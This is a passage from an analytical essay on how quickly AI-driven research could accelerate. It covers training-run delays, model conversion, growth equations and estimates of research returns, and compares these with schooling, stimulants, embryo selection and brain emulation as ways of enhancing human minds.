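Some conversions take only a few hours. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) replaces attention in some of a model's layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Converting models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights took that long on a single chip, and throughput rose as more layers were replaced. But the best layers to replace depend on the task, so they are chosen for a particular one, such as answering medical questions. An AI that does research has to perform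 many different tasks, and a conversion that suits one may make it worse at another.

More drastic changes are possible. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) transfers what a Transformer has learned into Mamba, a different architecture, with linear attention as a halfway stage. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes methods for turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, or into a diffusion model, which can work on many tokens at once. It also reports that developers have changed a model's attention mechanism for a small fraction of the original pretraining cost.

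Conversion can also make a model lose some of its post-training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its converted models may be worse at following instructions and may lose some of the other behaviour trained into the originals. It says this problem is common in such conversions and that nobody yet knows how to restore the lost abilities efficiently. For an AI that does research unsupervised, becoming worse at following instructions could be worse than staying slow.

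These methods show that changing a model's architecture doesn't always require a new model. But most of them are meant to preserve the original's ability while making it less expensive to run. A company could then run more copies, but by Tadepalli's argument they would be of limited use if there were still research tasks that none of them could do.

### Why the inventor has to wait

Suppose an AI doing research discovers a pretraining method that needs half as much compute. The discovery doesn't make that AI faster or more capable, because its own weights came from the old method. Similarly, a teacher who finds a better way to teach children to read doesn't read any better herself. The AI's successor will benefit, but only after it has been trained with the new method.

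According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained the smaller of its next-generation models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Both use a related form of sparse attention, which DeepSeek switched on partway through pretraining. The smaller model's run used about 15,000 times as many tokens as the indexer's initial training, which was only the first stage of the V3.2 conversion.

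If a company does three-month training runs back to back and settles on its methods at the start of each, a new discovery takes an average of four and a half months to reach a finished model. That is six weeks until the next run begins, plus three months for the run itself. During that time, the researchers can find further improvements to pretraining, but only with the ability they already have.

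Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by training compute, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. An intelligence explosion that depended on new pretraining would need training time to shrink instead. But companies chose longer runs because they wanted better models, so the trend doesn't show that shorter runs are impossible.

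### Growth without infinity

Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. For a new pretraining method, this includes both the research and the training run. Most growth models leave out the generation time and treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately improved the system that made it.

When improvements need a successor, the time it takes to produce one can completely change how ability grows. Suppose an AI with ability *A* can design a successor with ability *A* + *A*², and each successor takes three months to produce. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after the fifth run. The doubling time falls from three months in the first run to an average of about eight days in the fifth. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite after any number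 of runs, and only four runs fit into a year.

The continuous version of the same model is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*²

where *t* counts periods of three months. Its solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after a single period. The equation therefore predicts infinite ability by the day the first real successor finishes training.

Ord shows that infinite growth in finite time requires ability to keep rising past every limit and the generation times to add up to a finite total. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many can finish by any date, so growth by then is finite however much each one achieves.

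If each run is 30% shorter than the last, however, the total is finite:

3 + 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10 months

The table compares this series with runs that stay at three months. It assumes that research takes no time of its own.

| Run | Finishes, if every run takes 3 months | Length, if each is 30% shorter | Finishes, if each is 30% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
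| 2 | 6 months | 64 days | 5.1 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 45 days | 6.6 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 22 days | 8.3 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 3.7 days | 9.7 months |
| 20 | 60 months | 2.5 hours | 9.99 months |

By the tenth month, the company has trained three models if its training runs stay the same length, but infinitely many if the runs keep shrinking. Even if each successor added only the same modest amount of ability, the total would become infinite. The series has the same form as Solomonoff's, but it applies to training time instead of chip speed.

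The company could keep shortening its runs and still finish only a finite number of them, however long it waited. If the first run took 3 months, the second 3/2, the third 3/3 and so on, the length of each run would approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit. Ten runs would take about 9 months, a hundred about 16 and a thousand about 22.

Nobody expects a training run to take no time or ability to become infinite. Ord's result is useful mainly as a check on models that predict infinity, because it shows that they depend on the loop becoming arbitrarily fast. It is less reassuring about the danger, since a 3.3-million-fold increase in fifteen months would still be an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

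He thinks an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall and the growth rate would rise. Once the generation time couldn't fall any further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, until improvements ran out and ability levelled off.

### Shorter runs or better models

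In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the training delay would probably postpone an explosion rather than prevent one, because a company can use better training methods to shorten training runs. In their example, training efficiency rises 30-fold. The company uses a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to about twenty days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model.

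The shorter run makes each generation less capable than it could have been. Each tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the whole 30-fold gain would add about 22. The threefold speedup reduces that by about 7 points.

The same trade-off applies to the series that adds up to ten months. To train an equally good model in 30% less time on the same chips, a company needs a method that is 1.43 times as efficient. By the tenth run, it would have used a 25-fold gain in efficiency just to shorten the runs, and by the twentieth, a gain of almost 900-fold. Any increase in ability would need further gains.

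Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem. Each generation has to improve on the last by enough to keep progress accelerating, and they say this may be impossible if every training run also has to be shorter.

They also argue that companies would have more reason to shorten training runs during an explosion. Suppose training methods become twice as efficient every month, and a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. A run that starts three months before that date keeps using the methods available when it started. A run that starts six weeks before the date has half as long, but its methods are 2.8 times as efficient, so it makes about 40% more progress.

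Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing. If effective compute per dollar grows continuously at a yearly rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The best length for a training run, in years, is *L* = 1/*g*, where *g* is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per year. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. It estimated that training runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the chips stayed the same and training methods doubled in efficiency every month, *g* would be 8.3 and the best length about six weeks.

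### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Davidson estimated the delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). He starts from an estimate that, with AI doing all the research, software would have to double about five times before the pace of research doubled. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

If a cycle has nine months of research and three months of training, five doublings of software cut the research to four and a half months but leave the training at three. If the company uses a sixth doubling to halve the training time, the cycle falls from twelve months to six. The pace of progress therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five, so retraining makes the acceleration about 20% slower.

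The delay from retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two.

Davidson also built a simple simulation to calculate how long software would take to reach infinity after AI took over all the research. Retraining caused a much longer delay in this simulation. In reality, some other limit would stop the software's progress before it reached infinity.

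| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long. In the simulation, runs are still that long when AI takes over and software progress suddenly becomes about ten times as fast as in 2025. The 20% estimate is for a case in which companies have been shortening their runs all along. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs are already much shorter when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

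Part of the delay in the simulation comes from sharing compute between research and training. The version with retraining gives half to each, whereas the version without it gives everything to research. A real company would also have to choose how to divide its compute.

In another respect the simulation may be too optimistic, because it lets a company keep training the same model with each new method as soon as researchers find it. DeepSeek's conversion shows that some new methods work on old weights. But if an important discovery needed a completely different architecture, the company might have to train a new model from scratch, and the delay would be longer than the table shows.

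### How short a run could get

A training run is a sequence of steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of tokens and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a company can't do all the steps at once, however many chips it has.

DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens in batches of at most 75.5 million, which means at least 424,000 steps. At ten seconds a step, training would take 49 days. If better chips and software cut each step to one second, it would still take five days. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, adding tokens to a batch does little to improve the adjustment each step makes to the model. Cutting training from days to minutes would probably require a way for models to learn from far less text.

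Post-training has a similar problem when the tasks are long. If an agent needs eight hours to complete a research task, the training algorithm can't learn from the result any sooner. It can learn from thousands of agents at once, but if it needs 200 rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced, training will take 67 days. A faster model would spend less time thinking during each task, but it would wait just as long for experiments to run.

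Ord expects each kind of feedback loop to have some minimum time. Eth and Davidson suggested in 2025 that researchers might get around slow training by modifying parts of an existing model, or even by developing a form of AI that needs no training. They expect slow training to give companies a strong incentive to look for alternatives. These remain possibilities, and the conversions developers have achieved so far mostly make models cheaper.

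Even a fairly long minimum training time would allow rapid progress. Suppose each run is 30% shorter than the last until runs reach a one-month minimum. The company would reach that minimum with its fifth run, after about nine months, and would then train twelve generations a year. Ability would rise about 4,000-fold a year if each generation were twice as capable as the last, and about threefold if each were only 10% more capable.

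## How fast humans can improve human minds

If training runs became short enough, an AI company could replace its AI researchers with better ones every month. Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all brought lasting growth, but people could never use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their neural circuits learn. He expects much faster growth from an AI that can make equivalent changes to itself.

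People do have some ways to improve their minds, and may soon have more. Schooling, drugs and devices work on people who are alive now, while embryo selection and gene editing work only on people who haven't been born yet. Most studies measure the results in IQ points. The average score is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Like a benchmark score for an AI, an IQ score is only a rough guide to how good someone would be at research.

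### Schooling

Of the ways to improve human minds, schooling has the best evidence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect, because people who do well on tests tend to stay in education longer. The underlying studies used three methods to avoid this problem.

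| Method | IQ points per additional year | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores when young but then got different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| Study laws that made pupils stay in school longer | 2.1 | 48 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The largest figure comes from children, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether this effect lasts into adulthood. The laws mostly affected pupils who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, and few of them were likely to become scientists. The 1.2-point estimate is the most relevant to researchers because it includes university education, but also the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that these studies have a serious design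 weakness, and finds a smaller effect after allowing for errors in the tests.

Researchers have usually spent close to twenty years in education already. Another year would take up 2.5% of a forty-year career, so the remaining years would have to be at least 2.6% more productive to make up for it. The knowledge a student gains might be enough to do that, but one extra IQ point probably wouldn't. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suspect that the benefit of each additional year eventually shrinks, though they know of no rigorous study that has tested this. They also know of none that has tested whether the IQ points people gain from schooling make them better at their jobs.

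### Drugs and devices

Stimulants work within hours, but it is doubtful that they help healthy people solve hard problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave forty adults methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. This is hard because taking the items with the most value for their weight often gives the wrong answer, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

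The participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. But the drugs made people work harder. Those on methylphenidate spent an average of 29 seconds longer on each problem, and those on dextroamphetamine 19 seconds. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack. Each move added less value than on the placebo, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less. People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on methylphenidate. Bowman and colleagues found that the drugs made people's choices more random.

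The experiment tested single doses on one kind of puzzle, so it can't show how a stimulant would affect months of scientific work. Other trials have found at most modest benefits. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study of healthy men, found that methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, but modafinil had no significant effect. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that none of several doses affected thinking, although the drug made people feel better. Some participants scored close to the maximum on the attention test without the drug, so the test might have missed a small improvement.

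Brain stimulation usually means passing a weak current or a magnetic pulse through the skull. Experiments on healthy people have given inconsistent results, and when people do improve at the task they practise, the improvement often doesn't carry over to other tasks. Brain stimulation is therefore not a reliable way to make someone a better scientist.

Brain-computer interfaces have made clearer progress, but mostly in restoring lost abilities. In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported that an implant allowed a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal speech. An implant that was faster than speech would let someone express a thought sooner, but the brain would take just as long to have it.

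### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods could change the brain itself. The simplest is embryo selection, which relies on the genetic differences between children of the same parents.

Embryo selection starts with a study that compares the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers find many small genetic differences, called variants, that are slightly more common in people with higher test scores. They then add up a person's variants, giving more weight to those with a stronger link to test scores, to get a polygenic score. A couple who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) typically have about five viable embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, calculate its polygenic score and transfer the embryo with the highest one.

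Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimate how much this adds compared with the average of the couple's embryos. If the score explains a share *v* of the variation in IQ between people, and there are *n* embryos, the average gain in IQ points is roughly

0.77 × 15 × √*v* × √(ln *n*)

For IQ, the genetic score explained 4.3% of the variation, so the formula gives a gain of 3.6 points with ten embryos. A simulation that used the DNA of 919 young Greek men to create virtual couples with ten embryos each gave a gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 points.

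Having more embryos helps surprisingly little. By the formula, choosing from a thousand embryos gives only 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. A better polygenic score helps more, but it would have to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

Other estimates are higher because they assume better polygenic scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, estimates a maximum gain of about 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, using a deliberately optimistic assumption about the score. According to the post, existing scores explain 4.9% of the variation in IQ. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculates an upper bound of 9 points for ten embryos, assuming that the score captures everything common genetic variants can explain, which he puts at a third of the variation in IQ.

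These are averages, and the result for any one child is much less certain. Karavani and colleagues consider a future score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would then have an expected IQ of about 106. But the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and about a quarter of these children would have a below-average IQ. The highest-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, and the parents would then have to use another.

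Companies already screen embryos for predicted IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, one such company, discusses possible IQ gains and why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents also consider disease risk, so the average gain among customers is probably smaller than the maximum.

Doctors and geneticists remain cautious. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* tested breast cancer scores and found that the differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It advises against using polygenic screening on its own in routine care. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic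 screening* explains that the scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants.

A gain of 3 points could still matter to science if progress depends on a few exceptional people. If every child in a population gained 3 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 390. But every couple would have to use IVF, produce ten embryos and choose only for IQ.

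### Repeated selection and gene editing

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over the next fifty years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists learned to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Scientists could then select many times without waiting for anyone to grow up. They would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round. This is called iterated embryo selection. If each round took a year and added 3 IQ points, ten rounds would add 30 points in ten years. Ten generations of ordinary reproduction would take around 250 years. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry, suggests that the method could raise a heritable trait by several standard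 deviations, which for IQ are 15 points each.

The gains might not keep adding up. Researchers derive polygenic scores from existing people, but after many rounds an embryo would have a combination of variants that no living person has, so the score might no longer predict much. Scientists would also have to start with enough unrelated couples to avoid inbreeding.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing this safely in humans is much harder. Even after a laboratory produced healthy-looking embryos, it would take years to establish that the children were healthy too.

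Gene editing could go further, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and many countries prohibit editing embryos for use in pregnancy. He had targeted a single gene, whereas IQ depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect. Researchers often can't tell from the studies behind polygenic scores which variant causes an effect and which merely tends to be inherited with it. Anyone who tried to raise IQ this way would therefore have to make many edits without knowing which would work.

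### A loop that takes a generation

A selected child needs 20 to 30 years to become a researcher who could improve the method of selection. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much such a delay matters. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. Almost all of these appeared immediately, but 0.6% came from later radioactive decay. The reactor couldn't sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, so the number of neutrons took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006 per generation, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

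The neutron example shows that the same gain per generation can produce much slower growth when generations take longer. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and improvements in intelligence may not behave like neutrons. The table compares how soon each way of improving human minds could help research.

| Route | Likely gain | Time before it could help research |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | No reliable gain on hard problems | Hours |
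| Additional year of university | About 1 IQ point, possibly less | One year |
| Best of ten embryos | About 3 IQ points with the 2019 score | 20 to 30 years |
| Ten yearly rounds of iterated selection | About 30 IQ points if the gains add up | 30 to 40 years, once the technology exists |
| Newly pretrained AI model | Varies with the training method | Three months or more |

A company that did three-month training runs back to back could train a hundred generations of AI models in 25 years. If each generation were 3% more productive at research than the last, the final one would be 19 times as productive as the first. Embryo selection would complete one round in that time, so that round would have to make researchers 19 times as productive to keep up. AI companies may not be able to find a hundred improvements in a row, but even ten generations would take just two and a half years.

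Selected children would also replace the existing researchers gradually. Suppose every child from now on were selected, and researchers worked from the age of 25 to 65. The first selected researchers would start work in 25 years, and they would make up half the workforce in 45. By contrast, an AI company can switch all its copies to a new model as soon as that model is ready.

Researchers can improve genetic selection without waiting for the selected children to grow up. They can collect more DNA, develop better polygenic scores and test them on adult siblings. Karavani and colleagues tested a score for height this way in 28 large families and found that the child with the highest score usually wasn't the tallest. But a better score can't help anyone who has already been born, just as a new pretraining method helps only the next model. The next human generation, however, takes decades.

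Iterated selection has the same problem. Its rounds could be short because nobody has to grow up between them, but that also means the rounds themselves don't produce researchers who can improve the method. Such researchers can appear only after a child from the last round grows up.

By then, AI may have made the result less important. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggests that iterated selection and copying human minds into software might be the only two enhancement technologies powerful enough to affect how AI turns out. It also warns that smarter people might build advanced AI sooner, before anyone has learned to make it safe.

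Methods that work on adults avoid the long wait, but nobody has shown that their benefits compound. A second dose of a stimulant the next day repeats the effect of the first instead of building on it. Better-educated people may design better schools, but their pupils then need many years to grow up and improve the schools in turn. A chemist on a stimulant might discover a better one, then use that to discover another. This would become an explosion only if each drug improved the chemist's work enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next discovery. The trials so far give little reason to expect that.

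### Human minds as software

All these methods are limited because a person's mind can't leave their brain, which was built for one lifetime. Whole brain emulation would remove this limit by scanning someone's brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, and the simulation would think as that person does. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strongly each connection affects the next neuron.

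In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described what he expected to happen if brain emulation worked. The first emulations would be very expensive because their makers would copy every detail that might matter. The makers would then look for details to leave out, and he thought they would easily make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run before further savings became hard to find. As emulations became cheaper than human workers, they would take over most of the economy. Some of them would work on better chips and better emulations, and the economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had forecast that the world economy would double every month to every year, whereas doubling now takes decades.

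The economist James Miller, who also took part in the debate, suggested that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. If chips doubled in speed every eighteen months and the emulation sped up with them, it would catch up with the person in about five years. After ten years, it would think ten times as fast as the person, with no change to the design of its brain.

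Carl Shulman argued in a guest post that this could lead to an explosion. A project that had made emulation affordable could stop hiring engineers and run copies of the ones it had scanned. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving the technology, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

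With the hardware fixed, *e* rises as *s* rises, because research makes the emulations more efficient. Suppose people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years on the project, and its hardware can run 10,000 emulations. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the workforce doubles about every eight months. With ten times the hardware, it doubles about every 25 days.

In Shulman's equation, more hardware makes everything happen faster, but each doubling of the workforce takes less time than the last only if research raises efficiency by enough. This is a weaker claim than his conclusion that a small amount of hardware would produce little feedback and a large amount would cause an explosion. Suppose *e* rises with the square root of *s* instead. The workforce then takes two years to double and another four years to double again. Ten times the hardware shortens them to about 2.4 and 4.8 months,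 but the second doubling still takes twice as long as the first. With enough hardware, progress could therefore be very fast at first even if the feedback were too weak to keep it accelerating.

Shulman also asked what AI researchers could achieve if they were emulations that could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies. Such an emulation would have to run about 110,000 times as fast as a person, and a million copies at that speed would need a million times the hardware of one. Emulations could probably do this only after chips and software had improved enormously.

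Hanson mainly objected that one project probably wouldn't pull far ahead of the rest, because its competitors could also raise money for research and information about its methods would leak. He and Shulman disagreed about who would benefit and whether it would lead to war, but neither doubted that human minds would get much more research done if they could run on fast computers and be copied.

Emulations of human brains would think faster on better chips, like the uploaded Intel engineers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, so being human doesn't prevent a mind from speeding up this way. AI has this advantage over a biological brain because it runs on chips and neurons can't.

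Making an emulation more capable would be harder than making it faster or copying it. A company that discovers a better training method can use it to train a better language model, but an emulation is a copy of a human brain, which nobody designed. Yudkowsky thought emulations would be difficult to improve without superhuman intelligence, and described Hanson's scenario as more of the same but faster. But he added that anyone who understood emulations well enough to make them a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them more intelligent.

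Researchers could try changes on a copy of a person's mind and restore a saved version if something went wrong. They could run many more experiments than on living brains, and each result might take hours instead of a lifetime. But every failed experiment could harm a mind as capable of suffering as the person it came from. Hanson thought such work could be ethical with willing volunteers, or with researchers who experimented on themselves.

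## Growth models in which research output adds research labour

People have found few ways to improve their own minds, but for most of history their research increased the supply of researchers. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming again. Progress accelerated as a result, but slowly, because each new inventor took a generation to grow up.

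### More food, more people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer builds a simple model of this loop. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that a technology costs the same to invent however many people use it. Doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of technology. He also assumes that population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so better technology ends up supporting more people instead of making each one richer. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

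Kremer's population estimates fit this pattern for most of history. The world's population took about 1,100 years to grow from 100 million to 200 million, which it reached around the year 600. It then took about 900 years to pass 400 million, 300 to reach 900 million, 120 to reach 1.8 billion and 50 to reach 3.7 billion. Under steady exponential growth, each doubling would have taken the same time. The early figures are rough, but Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes the same long period as one in which technology and population grew while living standards barely rose.

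Better tools seem to have sped up progress largely by supporting more inventors. Kremer finds that if each technology had instead made the next one easier to invent, regardless of population, matching the population record would require technology to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not accelerate like that. He also finds that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger populations at the start advanced faster.

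In 1960, three electrical engineers extrapolated the trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. In Kremer's fuller model, this happened because population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually grew faster and incomes rose. People with higher incomes had fewer children, so better technology no longer added inventors at the old rate.

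An AI company's workforce would not have this particular brake, because the company decides how many copies to run.

### Why a fixed workforce slows down

Kremer's simple model predicts that technology should have grown faster and faster as the population rose in the twentieth century. It didn't, and the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with *R* for research effort, it is

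d*A*/d*t* = δ *R*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because they repeat some of each other's work. The idea-difficulty parameter, β, measures how much harder further improvements become as *A* rises.

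Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ *R*^λ *A*^(−β)

If *R* stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as technology improves, so steady growth requires a growing research workforce. Jones argued that in practice a growing population provided the extra researchers.

There is good evidence that β is above zero. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues of the research behind Moore's law. The chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell even more steeply in medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

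### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that *A* measures how efficiently those chips do research work. Research effort is then *C* × *A*, the amount of AI labour, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ (*CA*)^λ *A*^(1−β) = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives

growth rate of *A* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

*A* now appears twice, once because better software enlarges the workforce and once because it uses up the easier ideas. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the enlarged workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty, and slows if β is larger. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. As in Shulman's equation for brain emulations, more chips make every doubling quicker but don't make the doublings accelerate.

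*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. The two are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values generally differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

With those values and a fixed human staff, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−0.4), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^0.4 times as long as the last, or about 32% longer. If AI does the research instead and ideas are just as hard to find, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 74% longer than the last with a fixed human staff and still takes 15% longer with AI researchers. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year in every case.

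| Who does the research | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.4 | 15.8 months | 12 years | 47 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.4 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| Fixed human staff | 0.8 | 20.9 months | 147 years | 344 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Even when β is 0.8, AI researchers complete ten doublings far sooner than a fixed human staff would. But the progress isn't self-sustaining, because each improvement adds less labour than the next one requires.

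With AI researchers and β at 0.4, the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of *A*. This happens to match Davidson's starting estimate in his note on retraining. If the pattern continued forever, *A* would become infinite in less than eight years, which is impossible for the reasons Ord gives. He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*, then *A* grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

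### What values of *r* researchers have found

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β separately. If technology grows at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of further progress. In that case *r* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Moore's law gives an *r* of roughly 5 by this method. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, while research effort increased eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Chip research became much harder, yet chips improved far faster than research effort grew. If the chips had been doing the research, they would have supplied more than enough additional labour. But they weren't doing it, and the measure of effort also includes spending on equipment,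 which makes *r* higher than it would be if only labour increased.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI software research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They used the number of people who had published papers in each area as a stand-in for research labour. Tadepalli lists two of their estimates alongside others, including one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues.

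| Area | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant area, but this is a single estimate, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons the true value could differ. Compute was growing throughout the period, and gains that depend on larger training runs would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out post-training and better scaffolds, which would make them too low. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields the researchers include.

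The estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the equation for AI labour is easiest to justify for inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns in both.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

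But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is possible, since Kremer notes that larger populations allow more specialisation and exchange of ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers get in each other's way. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about two years with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6, instead of 17 months. Progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β.

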